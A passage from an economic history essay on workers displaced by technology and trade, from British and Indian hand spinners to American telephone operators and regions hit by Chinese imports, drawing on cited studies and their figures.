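The obvious new job for a spinner was weaving, and some women took it. Burnette thinks that more women became handloom weavers, although men still outnumbered them. But weaving could not have absorbed most of the spinners. Britain gained about 200,000 handloom weavers between 1780 and 1820 and lost work that had occupied some 700,000 spinners. Even if every new weaver had been a former spinner, about seven in ten spinners would still have needed other work. The growth in weaving was also concentrated in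 the North, while spinners lived all over the country.

The best-paid spinning also went to men. Tertzakian (2024), in *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning*, studied 845 records of spinners who worked for Samuel Oldknow, a Lancashire cotton manufacturer, between 1788 and 1792. They probably used hand-powered mules, at home or in small workshops. Men and women got the same price for yarn of the same quality, but men came to make nearly all the finest yarn, which paid best. Fine yarn was easier to spin on long mules, which took considerable upper-body strength to drive.

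Strength explains why men first got the job of mule spinning better than it explains why they kept it. From the 1830s mill owners could buy a "self-acting" mule that moved its own carriage, but men still kept the job. Historians have offered several reasons, including the unions' power to exclude women, men's usefulness as supervisors and the cost of reorganising a mill. In Glasgow, male spinners had violently attacked women who worked the mules and the employers who hired them. Women and girls made up 57 per cent of the workers in a large survey of factories in 1833, but two thirds of them were aged twenty or under. A thirty-year-old woman in a factory earned a third of a man's wage.

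Humphries and Schneider argue that, for families far from the mills, the loss of spinning made wives dependent on their husbands' pay before that pay could support a household, and that many turned to parish relief. Schneider also suggests that this loss helps explain why women's paid employment in Britain did not regain its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. It was probably only one cause among many, because so much else changed in those two centuries.

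### India

Oldknow's fine yarn went into muslin, the light cotton cloth that Britain had until then bought from India. India had been the world's leading exporter of cotton cloth, but its trade with Britain quickly reversed. Romesh Chunder Dutt, a retired colonial official, gave the figures in his classic nationalist history of the Indian economy. In 1814 Britain imported about 1.27 million pieces of Indian cotton cloth and sent India about 0.8 million yards. By 1835 it was importing 306,000 pieces and sending nearly 52 million yards.

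The last figure comes to only a quarter of a yard each for perhaps 200 million Indians, so up to the 1830s British cloth mainly hurt the weavers who had produced for export. Thomas Ellison, a Liverpool cotton broker writing in 1886, estimated that Britain supplied about 4 per cent of the cotton goods Indians used in the early 1830s, over a third by the late 1850s and nearly 60 per cent by 1880.

Indian hand spinners, mostly women working at home as in England, probably lost more than the weavers did. The best-known estimate is by the economist Amiya Bagchi, who in 1976 compared a survey of part of Bihar, in eastern India, from 1809–13 with the census of 1901. He found that the share of people who lived by industry had fallen from about a fifth to less than a tenth, and that most of the loss was in spinning. The historian Marika Vicziany objected that the early survey consisted of rough local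 estimates that should not be compared with a modern census. One region also cannot represent all of India.

Estimates of the national total are even less reliable. If 200 million people each used 1.5 pounds of cotton yarn a year, they needed 300 million pounds. At the English rate of about 2.5 pounds a week, spinning that much was full-time work for 2.4 million Indian women. If they spun only two days in five, as Allen assumes for English spinners, it occupied 6 million. At a pound a day for 250 days a year, it took 1.2 million. Estimates of the lost work can't be much more precise than "several million, many of them part-time."

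Dutt blamed British policy as much as British machines. Britain had put duties of 70 or 80 per cent on some Indian cloth, while its own cloth entered India at duties of a few per cent. In Bengal, the East India Company's agents tied weavers to low prices by lending them money in advance. British tariffs can explain why Indian weavers lost customers in Britain, but not why they lost customers in India. Colonial rule still mattered there, because an independent government could have taxed Lancashire's cloth.

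The economists David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson argued in 2008 that India's textile industry began to decline before British factories could have caused it. The Mughal Empire, which had ruled most of India, broke up in the eighteenth century. War, heavier rents and a run of droughts reduced harvests, so grain became expensive. Spinners and weavers lived close to subsistence, so their money wages had to rise with the price of food, and this made Indian cloth more expensive abroad. In their account, falling British prices became the main cause only after about 1810. The two economists infer what happened to jobs from prices and wages. This evidence shows that Indian producers were under pressure well before 1810, but not how many of them left the trade.

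About two million handlooms were still in use in India around 1940. Tirthankar Roy, a historian of Indian crafts, argues that so many weavers survived because machine-made yarn, first from Britain and later from Indian mills too, cut their largest cost. They also kept markets that suited mills badly, such as saris with elaborate woven borders. But the number of looms is weak evidence of what the weavers earned, since English weavers had also kept working for decades while their pay fell.

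These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Clingingsmith and Williamson are strongest on the export trade before 1810, Dutt on the decades after that, and Roy on the weavers who remained in the late nineteenth century. The spinners fare poorly in all three. The cheap yarn that kept Roy's weavers in business had put the spinners out of work.

### Why so few people remember them

Little of this work left a record. Griggs's account books survive only because his family fell out and went to court. Britain's census recorded no individual occupations until 1841, and that year enumerators did not have to list the occupations of wives. A married woman who had spun for wages in 1790 and one who could find no work in 1841 therefore look much the same in the records. Schneider adds that some historians thought women left paid work because they preferred housework or leisure. India had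 no general census until the 1870s, after hand spinning had lost much of its market.

The gains were easy to count because British statistics recorded mill output, cotton exports and factory wages, but hardly any statistics had recorded the earnings that cottage workers lost in places like Suffolk and Bihar.

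## What losing a job does to a worker, and why the next generation adjusts instead

Nobody can follow an Essex spinner through the years after she lost her work, but American workers since the 1970s are easier to follow because employers report each worker's pay every quarter to the state unemployment insurance office. Economists can link these reports to see what a person earned before, during and after a job loss.

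It is hard to estimate what a laid-off worker would have earned otherwise, because the pay of someone dismissed for poor performance might have lagged anyway. Economists therefore study mass layoffs and plant closures, in which so many people lose their jobs at once that individual performance explains little. They compare these workers with similar people who kept their jobs, and treat the earnings gap that opens between the two groups as the cost of losing a job.

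### A quarter of former pay, for years

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) set the pattern for this research in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*. According to their 1992 working paper, they drew a 5 per cent sample of Pennsylvania's employees and kept those who had worked for the same firm since at least 1974. Of these, 9,568 left their firm between 1980 and 1986, at a median age of 37, and 14,028 stayed. They counted a departure as part of a mass layoff if the firm's workforce in the following year was more than 30 per cent below its late-1970s peak.

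Six years after a mass layoff, workers who had lost their jobs still earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected (in 1987 dollars), a loss equal to 25 per cent of their former pay. Their earnings recovered little after the third year. Their pay had begun to fall below the expected level about three years before they left, when temporary layoffs also became more frequent, and it was already $1,000 short in their final quarter. Measuring the loss against their last year in the old job would have made it look only about half as large. Workers who left firms that were not shrinking, many of them presumably by choice, caught up with their expected pay within three to five years.

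The 25 per cent figure understates the loss for some of these workers. The sample left out anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages in Pennsylvania, and about a fifth of the long-serving workers who left their firms never earned wages there again. Some of them had retired or moved away, but the rest lost far more than a quarter of their earnings. The figure is probably too high for other times and places. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, a later study of Connecticut, found losses of more than 30 per cent at first but at most 15 per cent six years on. In both states the losses fell mainly on people who drew unemployment benefits, and Pennsylvania had unusually many of them.

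Losing the use of a skill explains only part of the lost earnings. Manufacturing workers who left manufacturing earned 38 per cent less than expected, but those who found another manufacturing job still earned 18 to 20 per cent less, whether or not they stayed in the same narrow industry. They had probably lost something tied to the old employer, such as seniority pay or a job that happened to suit them, though Jacobson and colleagues could not tell what it was. Workers who kept their jobs at the same firms also fell behind workers elsewhere in the state in pay, so using them as the comparison group shrank the estimated loss by about 20 per cent.

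### Health and death rates

Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the same Pennsylvania records to federal death records running to 2006. Among men with long service, the death rate in the year after displacement was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected. The excess then fell steeply, but twenty years later it was still 10 to 15 per cent. If the excess lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose between 1 and 1.5 years of life expectancy. Men who lost their jobs close to retirement showed little effect.

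These increases start from a small risk. If 4 in every 1,000 men aged 40 die in a normal year, doubling that risk means 8 die.

Sick workers might be more likely to lose their jobs, which would produce the same pattern even if job loss harmed nobody's health. So the economists also compared whole firms, pooling the workers who lost their jobs with those who stayed, and found consistent results. They attribute much of the lasting effect to lower and less stable earnings. Displacement cut these men's long-run earnings by 15 to 20 per cent. Based on the correlation between earnings and death rates in the data, a fall of that size would account for 50 to 75 per cent of the long-run increase in deaths, and less stable earnings for another 20 to 25 per cent. This correlation doesn't prove that lower pay caused the deaths.

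European findings are mixed. Researchers found excess deaths among Swedish men for up to four years after their workplaces closed, but none in Finland. Europeans often have universal health insurance and typically lose less pay after a layoff, so the American figures may partly reflect weaker protections.

### The telephone operators

The Pennsylvania layoffs came in a deep recession, and nobody can tell from payroll records how many of them were caused by machines. The replacement of telephone operators is a clearer case of job loss from automation. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) follows both the women who lost those jobs and the women who came after them.

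In 1920 women at switchboards connected most American telephone calls by plugging wires into sockets. These operators made up about 2 per cent of the American female workforce, and about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born women with jobs. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer. Each new subscriber could be connected to all the others, so big networks needed more and more operators. In 1919 AT&T began installing mechanical switches that customers worked by turning a dial. Engineers prepared an exchange for two or three years and then switched it over in a few minutes. In large cities AT&T expected the equipment to replace up to 80 per cent of the operators.

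Because AT&T converted its exchanges to dial one at a time, similar towns lost their operator jobs at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the conversions from AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles. They focused on about 2,850 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had converted by 1940. Large cities tended to convert first, so the researchers controlled for population throughout.

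Following individual women was harder, because most changed their names when they married. The economists traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next using family trees that genealogists and descendants had built on a public website. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and family situation from the same neighbourhood, then checked whether the difference was larger in cities that had converted.

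| Ten years later (percentage points) | Aged 16–20 at the start | Aged 21–25 | Aged 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of being an operator, compared with neighbours, if the city had not converted | 17.2 | 24.6 | 39.5 |
| Effect of conversion on being an operator | −5.0 | −7.4 | −13.9 |
| Effect on working at all | −4.1 | −2.6 | −6.6 |
| Effect on being in a lower-paying occupation, among those still working | +7.4 | +12.5 | +9.0 |

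Older operators suffered the largest losses, mainly because more of them would have stayed. At every age, conversion removed roughly a third of the women who would otherwise still have been at the switchboard. Most younger operators would have left within ten years anyway, since turnover ran as high as 40 per cent a year. About half of the women over 25 who lost the career were not working ten years later. The estimates for younger women's employment are less certain. Former operators who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than those of comparable operators in unconverted cities. That figure compares typical pay by occupation, so it leaves out any loss of seniority within a job and probably understates the damage.

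The young women who reached working age after a conversion fared better. The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent at once, yet the share of young women with jobs barely moved, with a best estimate of a 0.03 percentage point rise. The margin of error is about 0.8 points either way, so the employment figures alone can't quite rule out a fall as large as the 0.7 points of operator jobs lost. The growth in other occupations is stronger evidence that young women found other work. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.5. Women in their early twenties often took secretarial jobs that paid about as well as operator work. Teenagers more often became waitresses, which paid less, so the new generation still bore some of the loss.

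Most of the additional secretaries worked in local industries that had not employed any before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that lawyers, doctors and other employers had wanted such workers all along but could not compete with the telephone company for them. If so, these jobs were new tasks in the loose sense that a familiar kind of work spread to new employers. The jobs did not come from cheaper telephone service, since AT&T usually raised its rates after a conversion. Dialling also saved businesses little time, which Feigenbaum and Gross calculate at less than an hour and a half per telephone per year.

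The recovery depended on local conditions. Employment did fall after conversions in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, and women's work recovered less well in manufacturing cities, where most jobs went to men. The young women were also white, which gave them access to office jobs that employers often denied to others. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. The women had a large advantage over the hand spinners because the growing jobs were in their own town and open to people like them.

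### What predicts who recovers

Older workers generally lose more than younger ones. Most of the estimates below come from studies that Manning and Aguirre reviewed to build an index of how well people in each occupation could cope with displacement. Farber found that Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. Gathmann and colleagues found that mass layoffs still reduced employment among workers aged 51 to 65 by 3.4 points four years later, but had almost no effect on those under 50, who were more willing to move. Young workers can also lose earnings for years. In one study, displaced young men earned 18.3 per cent less at first and 9.1 per cent less after five years, and losses that start early can add up over decades.

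In Pennsylvania, however, Jacobson and colleagues found that losses depended only slightly on age, probably because their sample included nobody over 56 and nobody with less than six years' service. Some of the apparent effect of age is the loss of seniority, and everyone in that sample had seniority to lose.

Displaced workers also tend to lose less pay when their skills transfer to other jobs. Researchers measure transferability by comparing the skills and activities that occupations require, then counting the jobs similar to a worker's old one. Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston found that earnings losses were 1 to 4 per cent smaller when transferability was 10 percentage points higher. That difference is modest, and it may matter more whether the new occupation is more or less demanding than the old one. Neffke and colleagues found that people who moved into more demanding occupations caught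 up with their expected earnings within seven years, while those who moved into less demanding ones never did. Some of that gap may come from differences between the workers, since employers choose whom to hire for demanding jobs.

Age and population density were among the strongest predictors of how much displaced Swedish workers lost in earnings, according to *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2023) by Susan Athey and co-authors. Workers in thinly populated areas lost substantially more, even after the economists allowed for many differences between workers and workplaces. A dense area has more employers who might want a given skill. Bleakley and Lin found that when American plants closed, displaced workers in denser places were less likely to have to change occupation.

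Density helps less when the whole area's economy is weak. Pittsburgh and Philadelphia are both big cities, but in 1982 and 1983 unemployment averaged 13.5 per cent in Pittsburgh and 8.5 per cent in Philadelphia. Displaced workers in the Pittsburgh region eventually lost $700 more a quarter than those around Philadelphia, even when they came from the same industries. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that even if all of Pennsylvania had been doing as well as Philadelphia, the average long-term loss would have been only 30 per cent smaller.

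Savings mostly help people get through the loss of a job, and do less to reduce the damage. Workers with savings can search longer and cut their spending less. But Card and colleagues found that severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened job searches without raising later wages by an economically significant amount. Longer unemployment benefits raised later wages by 0.5 per cent in an Austrian study and lowered them in a German one. Savings may do more for job security. Figueiredo and colleagues found that displacement lowered the chance of holding a permanent job by 19 per cent within a year, and that the fall was significantly smaller for workers who received a lump sum, especially if they had been short of cash.

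Researchers disagree about whether more educated workers lose more when they lose a job. Braga found that Americans with a bachelor's degree took wage cuts of 20 per cent after losing their jobs, while high school dropouts took cuts of 3 per cent. According to Manning and Aguirre, she explains this by saying that graduates lose more training that was useful only to their old firm. Athey and her co-authors, however, found that more educated Swedes lost less.

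The two results may differ because wages measure pay for time worked, while annual earnings also fall when someone is out of work. Suppose a graduate on $1,000 a week quickly finds a new job at $800, and a dropout on $500 a week finds one at $485 after being out of work for 30 per cent of the year. The graduate loses 20 per cent of both wages and annual earnings. The dropout loses 3 per cent in wages but about 32 per cent of that year's earnings. If this is what happened, the two studies are compatible, though differences between the American and Swedish labour markets could also explain the results. Mandemakers and Monden lend the first explanation some support, since they found that educated workers suffered less distress after job loss because their chances of new work were better.

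### Why adjustment waits for new cohorts

The generation after the telephone operators could take up typing or waitressing fairly easily, but some technologies create jobs that are much harder to move into. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares how electricity and assembly lines raised demand for factory trades after 1900 with how computing and communications raised demand for occupations such as scientists and managers after 1980.

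The census data follow American men for about forty years in each case. After 1900, employment in the favoured trades rose quickly, and men over thirty moved into them almost as readily as younger men. After 1980, pay in the favoured occupations jumped within a decade, but their share of employment did not rise until after 2000, and the growth came almost entirely from workers under thirty. Few older men moved into these occupations despite years of high pay.

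The economists' explanation is skill specificity, meaning how far the skills a technology rewards differ from those most workers already have. They describe each occupation by its mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks, and measure the distance between occupations o and p as

distance = sum over tasks of (share of the task in o) × log(share in o ÷ share in p)

Two occupations with the same mix of tasks are at distance zero. In an invented example, a labourer's work is 10 per cent cognitive, 40 per cent routine and 50 per cent manual. A machinist with a mix of 10, 50 and 40 is at a distance of about 0.02 from the labourer, and a programmer with a mix of 70, 20 and 10 is at about 1.06. In the economists' data, the occupations that gained from computing were much further from the rest of the economy than the factory trades were in 1900. The evidence for the earlier period is weaker, because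 the economists had to assume that the ranking of occupations by task in 1900 resembled the ranking in the late twentieth century.

Their model turns this into a prediction about timing. Workers who are already employed have the skills they have, and can only choose which technology to work with. New workers can choose which skills to acquire. The number of workers a generation supplies to the favoured technology, relative to the rest, then follows approximately

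relative supply = θ × relative wage now + ψ × q

with every term expressed as a percentage change from before the innovation. Here θ is how readily workers of any age switch when pay rises, q is the value, seen from the start of a career, of the extra pay to come, and ψ is how strongly newcomers respond to it.

If the skills are specific, θ is close to zero, and hardly any incumbent workers can switch when demand rises. Pay in the favoured occupations therefore rises sharply. This raises q, and young people train for the work. As they replace retiring workers, supply grows and the extra pay shrinks. With θ at zero, the model reproduces the computing episode, including the delay and the gap between young and old. With a larger θ and everything else unchanged, it reproduces the factory episode. Raising θ from 0 to 3 also cuts the welfare loss from slow adjustment by a third.

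The model explains who moves into growing occupations, but not what happens to people whose old jobs disappear. A fifty-year-old bookkeeper who never became a programmer may have been comfortable in 1990. The Pennsylvania and telephone evidence shows that having similar work available is not enough to protect people who do lose their jobs. Secretarial work was close to switchboard work, yet older operators still ended up worse off. Similar skills make it easier to get another job, but workers lose the seniority they built up in the old one.

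Import competition produced the same division between generations, with young newcomers filling the jobs that returned to exposed American regions.

### When technology changes faster than cohorts turn over

Adjustment through new workers is slow. If careers last forty years, one worker in forty retires each year. Suppose an occupation needs to grow from 5 to 15 per cent of the workforce, and no existing workers switch into it. A quarter of all new workers must choose it to reach that share in twenty years, or 45 per cent to reach it in ten.

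New workers also need a reason to train. Suppose the right skills add $10,000 a year to someone's pay. At a 5 per cent discount rate, forty years of that is worth about $172,000 at the start of a career, ten years about $77,000 and five years about $43,000. Training that costs $60,000 in fees and lost wages therefore pays off if the skills last forty years, but not if they last five. The model of Adão and colleagues assumes one permanent innovation, after which young people can safely plan a career. If the next innovation makes their skills obsolete within a few years, the young workers on whom the adjustment depends become incumbents with the wrong skills, and those who expect this may not train at all.

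If a machine arrived everywhere within a few years, displaced workers would also be unable to find their old work by moving. Telephone operators who lost their jobs in one town could look for the same work in another, because the Bell system took decades to convert to dial service. Each city converted in minutes, but the system had reached only 32 per cent dial service by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, and did not finish until 1978. Older operators did move away more often after a conversion.

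How much this matters for AI depends on the skills needed to use it. In *Skill Specificity and the Pace of Technological Change* (2025), Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar suggest that people can use some AI tools, such as language models, with the skills they already have, which would allow faster adjustment than computing did. More advanced applications might need specialised skills, in which case the young would again be the ones to adjust. In *From Mainframes to Machine Learning*, Tambe (2026) matched job postings to workers' résumés and found that the gap between the skills firms want and those workers have is wide when a technology is new, narrows as it spreads, and then widens again. If this pattern holds, a worker who retrains when the gap is narrowest could still fall behind later.

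## American regions exposed to Chinese imports: places recovered, many workers did not

Unlike the telephone operators, Americans who made furniture, toys or clothes in the 2000s could not look for the same work in another city, because Chinese imports undercut their factories across the whole country within a few years. China supplied 0.7 per cent of the manufactured goods Americans bought in 1991, 2 per cent in 2000 and 7.9 per cent in 2007, according to the 2025 study by Autor and colleagues.

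The surge began in 1992, when Deng Xiaoping extended China's market reforms to foreign trade and investment, and sped up after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Output per worker in Chinese factories grew by 8 per cent a year between 1998 and 2007. Much of that growth came from moving people off farms and out of inefficient state firms, which a country can do only once. China's share of the American market stopped growing around 2010, and cheaper neighbours did not take over. Southeast Asian countries and Bangladesh raised their share of American manufacturing imports only from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent between 2010 and 2018. Autor and colleagues could therefore study nearly a decade of aftermath when they returned to the subject in 2021.

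### Why economists expected a milder shock

"Many of us were blindsided by the size of the China shock," wrote the Harvard economist Glaeser (2021). Economists knew that some factory workers would lose their jobs to cheap imports, but most expected those workers to find jobs in other industries or regions, which would spread the losses thinly. If 10,000 furniture workers from North Carolina joined a national market of 10 million people with similar skills, they would increase the number of people competing for jobs by only 0.1 per cent. Pay would fall slightly for less educated workers everywhere, and a former furniture worker in Hickory would end up no worse off than a shop assistant in Houston.

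Recent history seemed to support this view. Katherine Eriksson and colleagues later found that the surge in imports of Japanese cars and other durable goods between 1975 and 1985 had no effect on employment rates in the most exposed American regions. But those regions had relatively high incomes and many graduates and patents. Chinese competition mostly hit small and medium-sized towns in the Southeast and Midwest, where manufacturing had moved from the big northern cities.

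Earlier research also contained warnings. Studies of mass layoffs had found lasting earnings losses, and others had found that less educated workers rarely left a region after a downturn. Many northern cities that lost their factories after 1960 also lost population, but often only decades later. Bertrand (2021), in *Comments and Discussion*, reviewed the new evidence on Chinese imports and concluded that the expected migration to places with better jobs had largely not happened.

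### Measuring a region's exposure

Nobody can count directly how many jobs Chinese imports cost a region, since a factory may close for several reasons at once. Autor and colleagues instead measure how much Chinese competition grew in the things each region made:

exposure of a region = sum over industries of (industry's share of the region's jobs) × (growth in US imports from China in that industry ÷ size of the US market for it)

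The size of the market is what American factories ship, plus imports, minus exports, in a fixed base year.

Two invented towns each have a quarter of their jobs in factories. In the first, 20 per cent of all jobs are in furniture and 5 per cent in food processing. In the second, the shares are reversed. Furniture imports from China grow by an amount equal to 15 per cent of the American furniture market, and food imports by 1 per cent of the food market. The first town's exposure is 0.20 × 15 + 0.05 × 1, or 3.05 points, and the second's is 0.95. The economists allow for the share of jobs in manufacturing, so in effect they compare towns like these, which have the same share of factory jobs but make different things.

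Imports can also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with China. In a housing boom, Americans buy more furniture from both Chinese and American factories, so imports and local jobs grow together and the imports look harmless. If an American industry declines through its own failings and shops turn to China to fill the gap, the imports can appear to have caused the job losses.

To get round this, the economists use an instrument, a second variable that is related to American imports only through the cause they want to study. Their instrument is the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. Cheaper production in China can explain why Danes buy more Chinese furniture, but an American housing boom cannot. They therefore use only the part of the growth in American imports that they can predict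 from Chinese sales to those countries. They also use each region's mix of jobs from ten years earlier, which reduces the chance that local firms had already reacted to the surge.

The method could still mislead if something other than Chinese imports, such as a new machine, hit the same industries in all the rich countries. Autor and colleagues reply that the regions exposed to automation were mostly not the ones exposed to imports, and that technological change did not suddenly speed up after 2001. Researchers have also checked whether the exposed regions and industries were already declining before the surge, and in the large majority of these tests they were not. Towns that make the same products tend to be hit by the same shocks, so the 722 commuting zones contain less independent evidence than their number suggests. Econometricians have since developed margins of error that allow for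 this, and the main findings on regional employment hold up. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott also found large manufacturing job losses when they compared industries by how far American tariffs on Chinese goods could have risen before Congress made the low rates permanent.

### Losses that outlasted the surge

Autor, Dorn and Hanson first applied this method to American regions in a 2013 paper covering the years up to 2007. Regions more exposed to Chinese imports lost more manufacturing jobs. Other local employers did not make up for the loss, and people did not leave in larger numbers. The share of adults with jobs therefore fell by almost as much as the share working in manufacturing. More people also drew retirement, disability and medical benefits.

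In 2014 Autor, Dorn, Hanson and a co-author followed individual workers. People who had worked in exposed industries changed employers more often, and earned less over the following years, than similar people in other industries. The losses fell mainly on workers who were already poorly paid, while better-paid workers usually found another employer without losing much in earnings. Workers also lost earnings when imports hit other industries in their region. In *The China shock*, a review of this research, Autor, Dorn and Hanson concluded that local wages and labor-force participation stayed depressed for at least a decade.

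Their 2021 paper tested whether the regions recovered after the surge ended. By 2007, each extra point of exposure had reduced a region's manufacturing employment by 1.45 jobs for every 100 working-age adults. The loss reached 1.90 by 2015 and was still 1.79 in 2019. Other industries added almost no jobs in one dataset and a few in another. Averaged across the two, the fall in the overall employment rate was 86 per cent as large as the fall in manufacturing employment.

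The Great Recession of 2007–2009 may have caused some of the later damage, because the regions most exposed to Chinese imports also tended to be more exposed to the recession (the correlation is 0.48). But the recession cannot explain most of the manufacturing loss, four fifths of which had happened by 2007.

Regions differed widely, which the averages do not show. Raleigh-Cary and North Hickory, both in North Carolina, were among the most exposed commuting zones in the country. In 2000, 34 per cent of working-age people in Raleigh-Cary had a college degree and 17 per cent worked in manufacturing. In North Hickory, 16 per cent had a degree and 43 per cent worked in manufacturing.

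Across the country, Autor and colleagues found that regions with few graduates lost 2.47 jobs per 100 adults for each point of exposure, 1.74 of them in manufacturing and the rest in other industries. Their working-age population did not fall. Regions with many graduates adjusted as textbooks predict. People left, and each point of exposure reduced the working-age population by about 9 per cent by 2019. Employment rates eventually rose, and income per head had caught up by about 2016.

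The economists offer two explanations. Growing industries wanted graduates, so a town with few of them had little to attract new employers. And in a town built around one industry, suppliers, buyers and skilled workers had located there partly to be near each other, so when some left, others could follow. The evidence for the second explanation is weaker, since the differences between specialised and diversified regions are mostly too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

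### Did service jobs make up the difference?

*The China Shock Revisited* (Bloom, Handley and colleagues, 2024) finds a better outcome for the average region. It uses confidential Census records covering every private workplace outside farming, each linked to the firm that owned it. Between 1997 and 2007, exposed regions moved more jobs from manufacturing into services, and on average the gains in services offset the factory losses.

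About 40 per cent of the lost manufacturing jobs were at plants that stayed open but changed their main activity. A plant might stop making lamps, for example, and become the design office and warehouse for lamps made in China. Such plants employed fewer people after the change. Most of the service jobs that Bloom and colleagues attribute to Chinese competition were in large firms, and nearly all were in workplaces that paid well for their industry.

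Their average differs from the one in the earlier papers because of three measurement choices. They sorted workplaces by a newer industry classification, compared imports with the size of the market rather than the number of workers, as some earlier work had, and did not start in 2000. They do not call the other choices wrong. Their study ends in 2007, which keeps the Great Recession out of the results but also meant they could not follow the aftermath.

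The two groups of economists agree about where the recovery was weak. Bloom and colleagues find that almost all the plants that changed their activity were in well-educated areas, such as much of the West Coast and the large cities. New service jobs clearly outnumbered lost factory jobs in those areas, but barely replaced them in poorly educated areas with many factories. Bloom and colleagues estimate that Chinese competition explains half of the one-point gap in annual job growth between the two kinds of area.

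When a firm replaces factory jobs with service jobs, the new jobs may go to different people. Autor and colleagues could check this in the 2025 study because they counted workers as changing sector when their employer's plant did. Few factory workers changed sector this way, so most of the new service jobs at these firms must have gone to other people.

### Who filled the new jobs

In the 2025 study, Autor and colleagues report what happened in a region roughly 60 per cent more exposed than average, a difference of one standard deviation.

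By 2010, such a region had lost 0.8 extra manufacturing jobs for every 100 people of working age who had lived there in 2000. It had gained 0.5 jobs elsewhere in the local economy. By 2019 the manufacturing loss had grown to 1.4, about one factory job in seven, but the gain in other jobs had jumped to 3.5. The region therefore had 2.1 more jobs per 100 original adults than it would have had with average exposure. The researchers also trace where the extra workers came from:

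| Source of the change, 2000–2019 | Extra jobs per 100 adults of 2000 |
|---|---|
| People under 18 in 2000 who later took jobs in the region | +1.68 |
| Adults without a recorded job in 2000 who later took one in the region | +1.04 |
| Workers who left employment | −0.42 |
| Fewer workers arriving from other regions | −0.58 |
| Fewer workers leaving for jobs in other regions | +0.29 |
| Workers passing the age of 64 (the remainder) | +0.10 |
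| Total | +2.11 |

Many of the adults without a recorded job in 2000 were immigrants who had not yet arrived in the United States. The young entrants were mostly immigrants and US-born Hispanic people, and their numbers did not surge until about ten years after China joined the World Trade Organization. The exposed regions did not have unusually many children in 2000, so the young entrants were probably responding to the changed local economy.

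More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and most of the others were in shops and restaurants. Women took about three quarters of the net gain, and college graduates took more than 95 per cent. US-born white and Black workers without a degree accounted for nearly all the net losses. The loss among Black workers was nearly as large as among white workers, although Black workers held only 9 per cent of factory jobs in 2000, compared with 69 per cent for white workers.

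The new jobs also paid less. Of the net gain in jobs, 62 per cent was in the bottom third of the American earnings distribution in 2000, and only 6 per cent was in the top third. More than 80 per cent of the lost factory jobs had been in the middle and top thirds.

Autor and colleagues suggest that public money may partly explain why areas that had lost their best-paid work still attracted more jobs. Former factory workers who retire there bring in Social Security pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. That money pays for local nurses and care workers, some of whom bring children who need teachers. The growth of health care and schools fits this account, but the economists have not tested it.

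The size of the rebound is less certain than its direction. The 2025 study estimates that the working-age population of exposed regions grew by an extra 3 per cent if it allows for a region's earlier age structure or growth, and 5 per cent if it does not. If 75 of every 100 adults had jobs in 2000 and the employment rate then fell by a point, the lower estimate would leave about 1.2 more jobs than before, and the higher about 2.7 more. But the 2021 paper, which allowed for more differences between regions, found that the population of exposed regions had if anything fallen. The later estimate of the employment rate, a fall of about one point by 2019, is also too imprecise to rule out no change. Even so, it is hard to read these results as a recovery for the people who lost their jobs.

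### What happened to the factory workers

Autor and colleagues also followed the people who were already working in manufacturing in 2000. For every 100 of them, a standard deviation more exposure meant that in 2019:

- 1.19 fewer still worked in manufacturing in the same region
- 1.63 fewer worked in a different region
- 2.49 more worked in the same region outside manufacturing

Together, these changes leave about a third of one person fewer in work. The employment gap had been close to a full point in 2010, so most of it had closed. These effects may look small because they are for a difference of only one standard deviation. North Hickory was more than four standard deviations above the average on the 2021 measure. If the effects grew in proportion, about ten more of every 100 factory workers there would have moved into other local work.

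The employment figures also leave out many of the oldest workers, because the researchers drop people from the count once they pass 64. The results for 2019 therefore cover only those who were 45 or younger in 2000. Perhaps a third of factory workers were older than that, and older workers generally lose most when their jobs disappear. Part of the improvement after 2010 may reflect these workers dropping out of the count.

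Among workers who remained in the count, the lasting damage was to their pay. Factory workers who started in the bottom third of earners were less likely to have a job, mainly because fewer had moved up into top-third jobs. Workers from the middle third also reached the top third less often, even when they stayed in manufacturing in the same region, and more dropped to the bottom third. Workers who started in the top third lost jobs during the first decade but had almost caught up by 2019. The 2014 study had found the same division between low and high earners.

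Moving to another local industry was by far the most common adjustment for factory workers, but it made little difference to the region. Manufacturing employed about 10.6 per cent of working-age adults in 2000, so 2.49 moves per 100 factory workers equals only about a quarter of a move per 100 adults. The region added 3.5 non-manufacturing jobs per 100 adults, so former factory workers could fill only a small fraction of them. The researchers calculate that net moves out of manufacturing account for 6 per cent of the growth in non-manufacturing jobs and 14 per cent of the decline in manufacturing.

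The largest part of that decline, 56 per cent, came from young people who never took factory jobs. The generation after the hand weavers had also stayed out of a shrinking trade, but in exposed American regions many of the young people who took the new jobs came from families other than those of the old factory workers, and often from other countries.

### Why fewer people moved away

Workers became less likely to leave regions that had lost jobs, although economists had expected them to move away. Within two years of the shock, exposed regions were losing 0.4 to 0.6 fewer workers per 100 adults to jobs elsewhere than they would have without it. By 2019 the difference had narrowed to 0.29.

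Autor and colleagues list several possible reasons:

- Moving takes money, which people who have lost a good wage may not have, and means leaving family and friends who can help.
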